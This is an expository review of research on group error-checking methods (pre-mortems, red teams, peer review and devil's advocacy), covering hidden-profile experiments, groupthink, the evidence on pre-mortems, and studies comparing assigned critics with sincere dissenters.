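# Red teams, pre-mortems and mutual review: how well they correct errors, and what they need in order to work

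## What group error-checking is for and how its success is measured

Group error-checking means having people look for mistakes in a plan, a piece of work or a conclusion while there is still time to fix them. It takes three main forms. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A red team attacks a plan, system or conclusion as an opponent or sceptic would. In mutual review, peers check the work, as when one programmer reads another's code or a scientist referees a rival's paper. Armies, hospitals, journals and engineering firms have long relied on one or another of these, and AI developers have more recently adopted red teams and outside review.

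Psychologists would classify much of this as debiasing, their term for any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. The term fits only partly, because many mistakes don't come from bias.

### The errors

Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. An analyst who is "90 per cent sure" of each of a hundred forecasts and gets seventy right is overconfident. Confirmation bias is the habit of giving extra weight to evidence for what one already believes, as when a doctor who has settled on flu takes a stiff neck for another flu symptom. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long one's own tasks will take, as when a writer who has missed four deadlines promises the fifth chapter in three weeks. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* cites research finding that people are less prone to this error when they estimate how long someone else will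 take, which suggests one reason an outside checker might help.

Other errors arise only in groups. A hiring panel may spend an hour on the CV that everyone has read and never hear about the phone call that one member made to a former employer. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this in the laboratory by asking four-person groups of students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In 18 groups every member read the complete file, and 83 per cent of those groups chose A. In 38 other groups the experimenters split the file, so that each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. The four members together still had all the information, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose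 A.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts that everyone shares favour a worse option, and members can identify the better one only by pooling what each of them alone knows. Where the split file favoured Candidate B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. Members of groups with split files remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, though most of them had already read those points. This happened even though the instructions had warned everyone that the others might hold different facts. Stasser and Titus had also expected groups divided between B and C to discuss the candidates more thoroughly and find A more often, but they did not. Seven groups with split files did find A, and each happened to include at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

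The basic result has held up. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), pooled 72 studies covering nearly 4,800 groups and found that teams talk far more about what everyone knows than about what one member knows. They also found that teams of similar people share more than mixed teams do, although mixed teams have more to gain from sharing. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups offered money for finding the best option still chose the inferior one most of the time. Li, Naito and Shirado, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), gave human groups three tasks in which each member started with only some of the facts. After discussion, 38.5 per cent of answers were right, against 60.4 per cent among people who had all the facts from the outset. They then gave 65 tasks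 to groups of AI language models. The groups scored 30.1 per cent and single models with full information scored 80.7 per cent, though the 15 models tested are now more than a year old.

Groups also suppress doubts. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members' wish to agree stifles criticism, as when an adviser who doubts an invasion plan keeps quiet because everyone else seems sure. Janis developed the theory in the early 1970s from American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation in Vietnam, and he thought close-knit groups were the most prone to groupthink. The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for the role of closeness, but fairly consistent evidence that groups consider fewer options when a leader pushes a favourite.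 *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counts fewer than two dozen empirical investigations, which is few for such a famous idea.

### Why trying to be fair is not enough

Asking people to be objective does little, probably because these biases affect which facts come to mind and how much weight each one gets, and nobody can observe this in their own mind. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe such judgements as the product of mental processes outside conscious awareness or control. Someone who tries harder may just go over the same one-sided set of reasons more carefully. Extra motivation can also fail, as in an experiment Axt and To cite where financial incentives had no effect on how much people favoured the good-looking.

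*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite possibility corrected more of the bias than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as they could. This is probably because the prompt gives people a definite task. Most people believe they are already being fair, but to answer "would I have trusted this study if it had come out the other way?" they have to look for reasons they would otherwise have overlooked.

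The same approach works on anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to influence their later estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it. But the effects are modest and inconsistent. In the supplier-rating experiment of *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, the technique lowered an inflated average score for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 but left the score for service about the same. It is unclear whether the technique works better in groups. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, a study of people working alone, cites an earlier study in which a similar prompt helped small groups but not individuals. A pre-mortem or a red team can be seen as an attempt to build that prompt into a meeting or a job, so that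 nobody has to remember to use it.

### Bias, random error and ignorance

Suppose several engineers estimate the cost of a tunnel. If their estimates are too low on project after project, they are biased. If the estimates vary widely, some too high and some too low, the problem is random error. And if nobody has drilled into the rock, the engineers lack information that they can't get by thinking more clearly.

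Different kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging separate estimates reduces scatter but not a shared bias. Asking for reasons why the cost might double counteracts the bias but may not reveal an arithmetic slip, which a colleague with a calculator would catch in minutes. Only a borehole can supply the missing information. Hidden profiles are a mixed case because each member lacks information that the group as a whole has, so members need to share what they know. A checking procedure that fails may therefore have been sound but aimed at the wrong kind of error.

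### How the three devices differ

| Device | When it happens | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | After a team has drafted a plan, before it commits | The team itself | The plan and the assumptions under it |
| Red team | At any point from early design to live operation | People outside the team, from the same organisation or another | A plan, a working system or a conclusion, which they try to break or refute |
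| Mutual review | Usually once a piece of work exists | Peers with similar skills | The work: code, a manuscript, a drug dose |

Because of these differences, the methods are suited to different errors. A pre-mortem draws only on what the team already knows, so it can help with overconfidence and unspoken doubts but cannot reveal a danger that no member has heard of. Red teams can bring in outside knowledge and run tests, so they are better suited to correcting ignorance. Peers are well placed to catch slips, but less so to catch a mistaken belief common to the whole profession, because they had the same training. A devil's advocate, a group member told to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own view, works rather like a one-person red team inside the group.

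### Noticed, voiced, changed

For any of these devices to prevent a mistake, someone has to notice the flaw, someone has to voice it, and whoever holds the decision has to change it. The share of flaws that a group corrects is then a product:

share corrected = (share noticed) × (share of those voiced) × (share of those that change the decision)

Suppose a team notices 60 per cent of the flaws in its plans, voices 70 per cent of what it notices, and gets a change in half the cases it raises. Out of a hundred flaws, it notices 60, mentions 42 and corrects 21 (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21), so even this fairly observant team leaves about four in five uncorrected. The team would correct 35 if it noticed every flaw and nothing else improved, but 42 if the decision-maker instead acted on every warning.

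The figures are invented, and the chain is a way to keep track of corrections, not an established law of how groups behave. Its links probably affect one another, since people who expect nobody to listen may stop looking for flaws. It also counts a typing error and a fatal design fault as one flaw each. The chain is useful because it makes people ask where a given group is losing its corrections.

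Janis's cases show why that question matters. According to Esser, the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined them in 1989 and concluded that advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions agreed in public without being persuaded in private, while advisers in four other decisions had come to believe what the group believed. The advisers with private doubts needed a safe way to speak. A chance to speak would have done little for the others, who had no doubts to express and needed a way to notice the group's mistakes. Esser also describes an experiment by Carrie Leana in which groups under directive leaders accepted the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less.

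*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) gives direct evidence that it matters whether group members voice what they know. Three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time discussing facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to a single member. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their AI groups, where models could use a missing fact once another model had disclosed it but seldom searched for one.

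### Counting success

The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer or procedure finds. A false alarm is an objection to something sound. Judging a checker requires measuring both, because a reviewer who objects to every line has a perfect detection rate but raises a false alarm on every sound line.

False alarms matter most where errors are rare. An inspector checking 1,000 parts, ten of them faulty, might catch eight of the ten but wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about one objection in seven is right. A manager who learns this from experience will start to dismiss objections, including the right ones, and fewer faults will be corrected even though the inspector is as accurate as before.

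To calculate a detection rate, you need to know how many errors the work contained as well as how many the reviewers found. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, so researchers use planted-error studies, in which they insert known errors into a piece of work and score reviewers on how many they find.

Many studies of these methods use loose measures of success. The usual measures, from weakest to strongest, are participants' satisfaction, the number of objections, lowered confidence, errors found, decisions changed and results improved.

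Satisfaction comes last because people can enjoy an exercise that did nothing. In a related finding by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, information sharing correlated at .51 with people's ratings of how well a team had done, but at only .21 with objective measures such as profit or a simulation score. These figures come from only four and eight studies respectively, and part of the gap may exist because profits depend on much that a team cannot control. Still, a researcher who had only the ratings would have thought the benefit more than twice as large. Counting objections is slightly better, but the count includes false alarms as well as real errors, and people will raise objections when asked to.

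Lowered confidence is harder to judge because it is a gain only where confidence was too high. An exercise that lowers a team's confidence in a sound plan looks just as effective on this measure as one that lowers its confidence in a bad plan. More confident groups also don't always make better decisions. When Callaway and Esser regrouped the data from a 1984 experiment by how close-knit the groups felt, the closest groups were the most confident, but moderately close ones made the best decisions.

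The number of errors found is the first measure on the list that concerns the work itself rather than people's feelings about it, provided someone has separated the real errors from the false alarms. However, it doesn't show whether finding those errors changed the decision. Studies can measure changed decisions directly, but a group can also talk itself out of a good choice, so a study needs an independent standard for which choice was better.

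Group error-checking is meant to improve results, but improvement is hard to measure cleanly. A bad plan may succeed by luck, and an organisation launches most of its big projects only once, so it can't compare the result with that of the same project run without the checking. In one attempt at measurement, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 American decisions in international crises for faults in how the president and his advisers reached them. Decisions with more faults tended to have worse outcomes for American interests. This suggests that better procedure may bring better results, but the scores relied on histories written by people who knew how each crisis had ended, and a historian who knows that a policy failed may look harder for signs of bad procedure.

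## Pre-mortems: the procedure and what experiments have found

Doctors hold a post-mortem to learn why a patient died. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed that teams examine a project's failure before it happens, while they can still change the plan. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argued that projects fail partly because people who know of a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. His remedy was to make finding weaknesses everyone's task for an hour or so.

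### The five steps

The exercise starts with the project manager or another senior person explaining the plan, so that everyone criticises the same thing. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommends covering the first period of operation as well as construction, since a team may finish a plant on time and then find it hard to run. It also recommends holding the exercise early, because criticism is then less likely to sound like an attack on whoever did the work.

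Next, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. EFCOG's facilitators make the failure vivid by describing lawsuits, dismissals and former colleagues who avoid eye contact in the street. This changes the question from what might go wrong to what did. Someone who raises a problem in an ordinary meeting may seem disloyal, but in a pre-mortem that is everyone's job. Klein, quoted by the Process Excellence Network, says that "instead of looking like a bad teammate, you're pulling in the same direction" as the others.

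McDermott (2023) describes Klein demonstrating the problem at a masterclass in 2022. He gave the participants time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for comments on it. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that some events were in an odd order. Two decades earlier, she had sat in on one of Klein's pre-mortems and felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room.

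After the announcement, everyone spends several minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and forbids talking, because in open brainstorming the most vocal members set the direction and the rest follow. Writing first may also help with the hidden profiles that Stasser and Titus studied, because members write down what they alone know before the discussion settles on what everyone knows.

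Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded every reason. Taking one reason at a time stops the first speaker from using up everyone else's points. Starting with the manager probably helps too, because junior staff hear the person in charge describe how the plan could fail.

Finally, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The Process Excellence Network suggests dealing with the two or three most serious concerns and scheduling another meeting for the rest. EFCOG has the whole team write a response under each risk during the session. In Klein's version, the manager decides whether a warning changes the plan, and the manager may be the person most attached to it.

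One of Klein's cases involved software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting spoke up in the pre-mortem. He said one of the algorithms was too demanding for some of the laptops that planners had in the field. Planners would wait hours for answers they needed quickly, and he thought the project would be unworkable if nobody solved this. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut, which they had hesitated to mention. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. People on the team had known both the problem and the solution before the session. But Klein chose the case to illustrate his method, so we can't tell from it how often a session turns up nothing useful.

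### Where the "30 per cent" comes from

Klein's article cites one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened. Klein says they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred produced about 30 per cent more reasons for it, but that the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were. Someone who would have listed ten reasons listed about thirteen, and the extra three may or may not have been useful.

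Mitchell and her colleagues also tried to separate two features of prospective hindsight, treating the event as certain and placing it in the past. Certainty mattered more. People gave longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when they took the event as certain. A leader may therefore lose little by not asking the team to imagine themselves in the future, but could lose most of the effect by saying that the project "may have failed" rather than that it has.

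The mistaken version has spread widely. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it for software designers, and EFCOG repeats it for nuclear engineers. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* goes further, describing a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. Any evidence that pre-mortems produce correct warnings has to come from later work, and Collins calls that literature thin.

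### Effects on confidence

In the best-known experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*) gave 178 university students a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The students evaluated it under one of five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, or a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students who listed only cons were also looking only for faults, so the gap suggests that assuming the plan is certain to fail has an effect beyond that of looking for faults.

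The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. The rise could have been justified, if they had found and fixed real flaws, but it could equally have been renewed optimism based on untested solutions.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller test in which 53 students considered a university's plan for responding to a security breach. The plan gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the group that imagined failure, and only that group differed from the controls.

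In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues compared people who did a pre-mortem alone with people who did it in groups. They expected groups to lose more confidence but found no significant difference, though with so few participants they could easily have missed one. The setting also gave groups little chance to show an advantage. Klein's main argument is that the exercise makes it safe to speak, but students judging a password policy don't risk offending a boss or harming their careers, so experiments like these barely test it.

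A related method has failed to replicate. In 2004 Sanna and Schwarz reported that students overcame overconfidence and the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do poorly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce either effect in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). Their students considered a possible failure, whereas people using Klein's procedure treat the failure as certain, so the result casts more doubt on listing worries in general than on Klein's procedure.

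### Lower confidence or better calibration

People are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A pre-mortem that lowers a team's confidence from 90 to 70 per cent improves the team's calibration if 60 per cent of its plans succeed, but worsens it if 90 per cent do. If confidence falls equally for every plan, the team still doesn't know which plans to repair, so better calibration may not lead to better choices.

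Neither Veinott and colleagues nor Keysor and colleagues could tell these cases apart, because each experiment used a single plan and nobody carried it out. A better test would give some groups a sound plan and others a flawed one. A useful exercise should lower confidence in the flawed plan much more than in the sound one.

The evidence is slightly better for a related technique, in which people start from the finished task and work back through the steps. In the four experiments of *Backward planning*, people who planned this way predicted later completion times than those who planned forwards. In the fourth experiment, their predictions were also less biased, so they were more realistic as well as more pessimistic.

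### More reasons or better ones

A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes closest to testing whether pre-mortems find real dangers. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, many of them from government and the defence industry, and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports that 51 people used a pre-mortem and 50 used ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same project and recommend changes. The project was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

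A panel of senior faculty judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. They scored every risk for creativity and plausibility and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The pre-mortem teams were better at finding the serious, hard-to-predict risks that the original project team had missed.

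This is stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because some of the right answers were known from history. It still comes from one scenario and only about 20 teams. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the pre-mortem. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming together produced fewer unique ideas than people working separately, so part of the advantage could come from writing alone before speaking, which a team can do without imagining a failure.

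Auditors seem to benefit from pre-mortems too. Dickinson summarises an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms looked for fraud risks. Those who used a pre-mortem identified more and better risks than those who brainstormed.

The advantage shrinks when the alternative is closer to a pre-mortem. In later experiments at Michigan Technological University, where Veinott works, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. Some used a pre-mortem and others a worst-case method, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced. The reasons fell into different categories, so the methods may direct attention to different parts of a plan. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem did produce more reasons than the worst-case method.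 Groups produced more solutions than individuals.

### Blaming the weather

Imagining failure can also lead people to make excuses. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested whether a pre-mortem encourages self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting success to one's own skill while blaming failure on circumstances. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, while others imagined a good result, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

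The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were more likely to give reasons outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. Afterwards they were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, such as by doing research or revising their prediction.

Outside causes can be legitimate explanations for failure. People predicting a basketball game don't control the players, and two of the reasons in Klein's own article were a chief executive's retirement and a government agency's change of policy. A project manager can prepare for these by winning over a second executive or writing a plan that would still work if the rules changed. The danger is a list of only outside causes. Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals, but in a team, a colleague might point out a weakness that the person responsible would rather blame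 on outside events. The whole team might also agree to blame another department.

### Do projects turn out better?

The closest evidence on whether pre-mortems improve results comes from Michigan Tech research with 52 army cadets. Working in small teams, they completed six timed field exercises, half with a short pre-mortem and half with the usual military method of checking a plan. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. These measures of performance are better evidence than confidence ratings. However, the exercises were short, and managers of a large project have years in which to ignore or forget a warning.

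Dickinson also describes a study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that used a pre-mortem became better at seeing things from one another's point of view, and they acted early to improve their results. Acting early is closer to a real benefit than feeling less sure, but it doesn't show that the teams' work was better.

The largest field record comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility where contractors began using the method soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems, in which participants identified 1,232 risks. A typical session lasted about three hours and yielded 32 risks. Project teams later entered 425 risks in their formal registers. Of these, 313 (74 per cent) came from the pre-mortems, and the other 112 came from later reviews that went through each project part by part.

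EFCOG takes this as a sign of great efficiency, but the pre-mortems came first, and any competent team meeting at the start of a project would list the obvious risks and leave the others for later. The later reviews found major and minor risks in roughly the same proportions as the pre-mortems did, so the pre-mortems had not singled out the most serious ones. The number of risks on a register also doesn't measure how many failures a team avoided.

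Dickinson suggests repeating the pre-mortem halfway through a project, when teams know more and are more willing to change how they work. His only evidence is the opinions of 14 executive MBA students, but the risks found in Savannah River's later reviews suggest that one session at the start is not enough.

In government, even a successful exercise may leave no record to study. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of a pre-mortem can leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to water down a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in trusted groups, and put nothing in writing. Miller also led an outside red team that reviewed American military concepts from 2002 to 2007, and he reports that each of a couple of dozen reviews taught its members and sponsors something new. That is encouraging, but nobody can check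 which lessons changed a plan without a written record.

One much larger trial tested a different exercise from the pre-mortem. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid American businesses if their forecast of the next three months' sales came within 10 per cent of the actual figure. To encourage "contingent thinking", they had a random group of firms describe five possible sales figures, from lowest to highest, and give each a probability before making the forecast. The other firms answered the same question afterwards. Across 2,480 responses, the change of order had no measurable effect on any of five measures of forecast quality, including optimism and accuracy. A panel made up mostly of economists had expected it to raise the share of forecasts that earned the payment by 9.3 percentage points. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.6 points, with a standard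 error of 1.6, so a gain of the expected size is very unlikely.

These owners never assumed that their business had failed, and they didn't have to explain a bad result or discuss it with colleagues. The trial therefore counts against the simpler idea that picturing a wide range of outcomes is enough to improve a forecast. It is also a reason to be wary of expert intuition, since the debiasing exercise sounded sensible to economists but did nothing.

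### Klein's complaint about misuse

Klein thinks many people run pre-mortems badly. In 2019 he, Sonkin and Johnson wrote a manuscript called *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, about the misuse of the method on Wall Street. By the standard in his 2007 article, a leader who asks what might go wrong is holding an ordinary critique, and a team that writes a list but never revises its plan has skipped the last step.

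The complaint is partly justified for the discouraging results. The students Munnich and colleagues tested only listed reasons they might do poorly. Participants in the studies by Gandhi and colleagues did imagine a bad outcome, but they did so alone, with no manager to revise a shared plan. The same objection applies to much of the favourable evidence, though. The students who evaluated the flu plan had no stake in it and no superior to contradict. If Klein dismisses the discouraging results as unlike a real pre-mortem, he can't rely heavily on the favourable ones.

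## Assigned critics compared with people who really disagree

In a pre-mortem the whole team criticises the plan. Devil's advocacy is an older method that gives the job to one member, or to half the group, regardless of their own views. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the candidate's miracles fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She adds that the Church dropped the traditional role in 1983, but later asked the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had already called a fraud.

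Hitchens offered authentic dissent, meaning disagreement voiced by someone who holds the opposing view. Nemeth believes authentic dissent improves a group's thinking but assigned dissent does not. When she began testing the idea in 1998, management researchers had already published about two decades of experiments on assigned critics, many with favourable results.

### Two ways to assign an opponent

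In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, the group splits in two. One half drafts a plan and lists its assumptions. The other half criticizes both, but doesn't have to propose anything better. The drafters then revise the plan, and the two halves repeat the process until both can accept the plan.

Critics have more to do in dialectical inquiry, because they must write a full rival plan built on opposite assumptions. If a draft assumes that a firm's customers care mostly about price, the rival plan might assume that they care mostly about reliability. The two halves of the group debate which assumptions are more believable, then write a final plan together. Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, called the rival plan the fundamental difference between the methods. He suggested that groups might get the benefit of questioning their assumptions without writing a rival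 plan.

A 1986 laboratory study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which groups talked until they agreed. Groups using either form of assigned conflict made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups, and the dialectical inquiry groups identified the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

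The pattern held with more experienced people. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, studied fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus but lower acceptance of them, with no difference between the two methods. Low acceptance matters because managers who dislike a decision may carry it out half-heartedly. With experience, groups made better decisions faster, and their members reacted more favourably.

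Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for the gains. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members had averaged alone. Meeting added little for consensus groups, whose results were not significantly better than their members' individual average.

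Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments published up to then found that devil's advocacy beat the "expert approach", in which decision-makers receive a staff expert's recommendation and nobody challenges it. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, Valacich and Schwenk later interpreted the research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over unchallenged expert advice. Unchallenged advice is a different standard of comparison from a group that talks until it agrees, and perhaps a lower one, since somebody in a discussion may object without being told to.

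Individual experiments had more mixed results than these summaries. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk (1984) had people suggest strategies for a company after reading or watching an expert's report, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical debate. Others got no help. People given the critique suggested more strategic alternatives than those given the debate or the expert's report, but fewer changes within business functions such as marketing or finance than those who got no help. The critique may have shifted their attention to larger questions without giving them more ideas overall. It also reduced the expert report's influence on their final recommendations, but the debate did not.

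*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game, one with students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in the game better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it best, so assigned conflict doesn't always leave people dissatisfied. But *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* found that dialectical inquiry and consensus led to equally effective decisions when groups met only online.

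Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these methods from a fifty-year period. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad suggests two possible reasons. The experiments mostly used students and had no leaders, while the field studies mostly used practising managers and involved leaders. Field studies are closer to ordinary work, but when a company makes a plan only once, there is no other version to compare it with.

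### The same words from a believer and a role-player

None of these comparisons shows whether an assigned critic does as well as a real one. Nemeth designed her first experiment to test this. She seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and had them communicate only by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth had chosen a case where she knew from earlier tests that everyone would favour a low award, and everyone did.

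Participants received messages from the experimenters' program, not from the other people at the table. Each participant was told that two of the others agreed with her. In the no-dissent condition, the third agreed as well. In the other conditions, the third argued for high compensation, with the same arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter.

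Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case. Nemeth's team coded whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read, and whether it supported her position or the other side. People who faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the position they already held.

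Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate can make people surer of their first view, but the comparison she describes is with sincere dissent. To show harm, the advocate's listeners would have to be more one-sided than people who heard no dissent, and Nemeth doesn't report that comparison. Suppose people have four thoughts in favour of their own position when nobody disagrees, four when they face a devil's advocate and two when they face someone who sincerely disagrees. The advocate would then have failed to help, but would have done no harm.

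The second experiment tested whether the advocate's real opinion matters. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the participants didn't know, one they knew privately agreed with the majority, and one they knew believed the case she had been asked to argue. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the dissenter's comments from the same script every time. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality.

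Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The advocate's own opinion made no difference on any measure. An advocate known to be arguing her own view did no better than one known to be pretending. The advocate who was arguing her own view differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to take the role.

### Real disagreement among managers

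Nemeth's dissenter always followed a script, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) used people who really disagreed. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, they asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies which option each preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type used devil's advocacy and others did not.

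In the study, real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at preventing biased information search, in which a group asks mostly for evidence that supports what it already prefers. For example, a committee leaning towards one supplier might telephone only that supplier's happy customers. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect, probably because people who are less sure of their choice are more willing to look at evidence against it.

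Assigned critics were more useful in a later experiment. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action, as when a firm that has spent £10 million on failing software spends another £5 million to rescue it. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these choices to form three-person groups that agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

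This result doesn't fit a simple ranking of sincere critics above assigned ones. Assigning an advocate may have given the minority an ally, or at least made objections a normal part of the meeting. Alternatively, the advocate may have needed a real opponent in the room to supply good arguments. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, an assigned advocate would be useful alongside real disagreement and would replace it poorly.

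### Why a role-player may have less effect

An assigned critic who has just received the role may know only the obvious objections, while someone who really disagrees has had months to find the ones that are hard to answer, and may know facts that the others lack. The assigned critic may also stop after a few minutes, once she has done what the chair asked. Listeners may discount objections they think are only an act.

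Nemeth's scripts remove most of these differences. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave the same arguments and facts for the same eight rounds, so weaker arguments, less persistence or missing knowledge can't explain the gap between them. The remaining explanation is how listeners respond to the role.

Simple insincerity doesn't explain the gap either, because listeners gained nothing even when they knew that the advocate believed her own case. Nemeth argues that listeners treat someone who is playing a part as an actor, even when her words match her beliefs. They have little reason to engage with her because they can't change her mind, and she doesn't show the courage of someone who chose to stand alone.

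The German results suggest another possibility. If a competent colleague has read the same file and reached the opposite conclusion, that is itself a reason to doubt one's own. Nearly every plan has arguments against it, so an assigned critic who presents some gives little reason for doubt, but a sincere critic also shows that somebody found them convincing. This would explain why real disagreement affects confidence. It doesn't easily explain Nemeth's second experiment, though, where people knew that the advocate was convinced and should have become less confident. Perhaps they forgot what she believed once they thought of her as the advocate. An experiment could check this by asking participants afterwards what the advocate believed.

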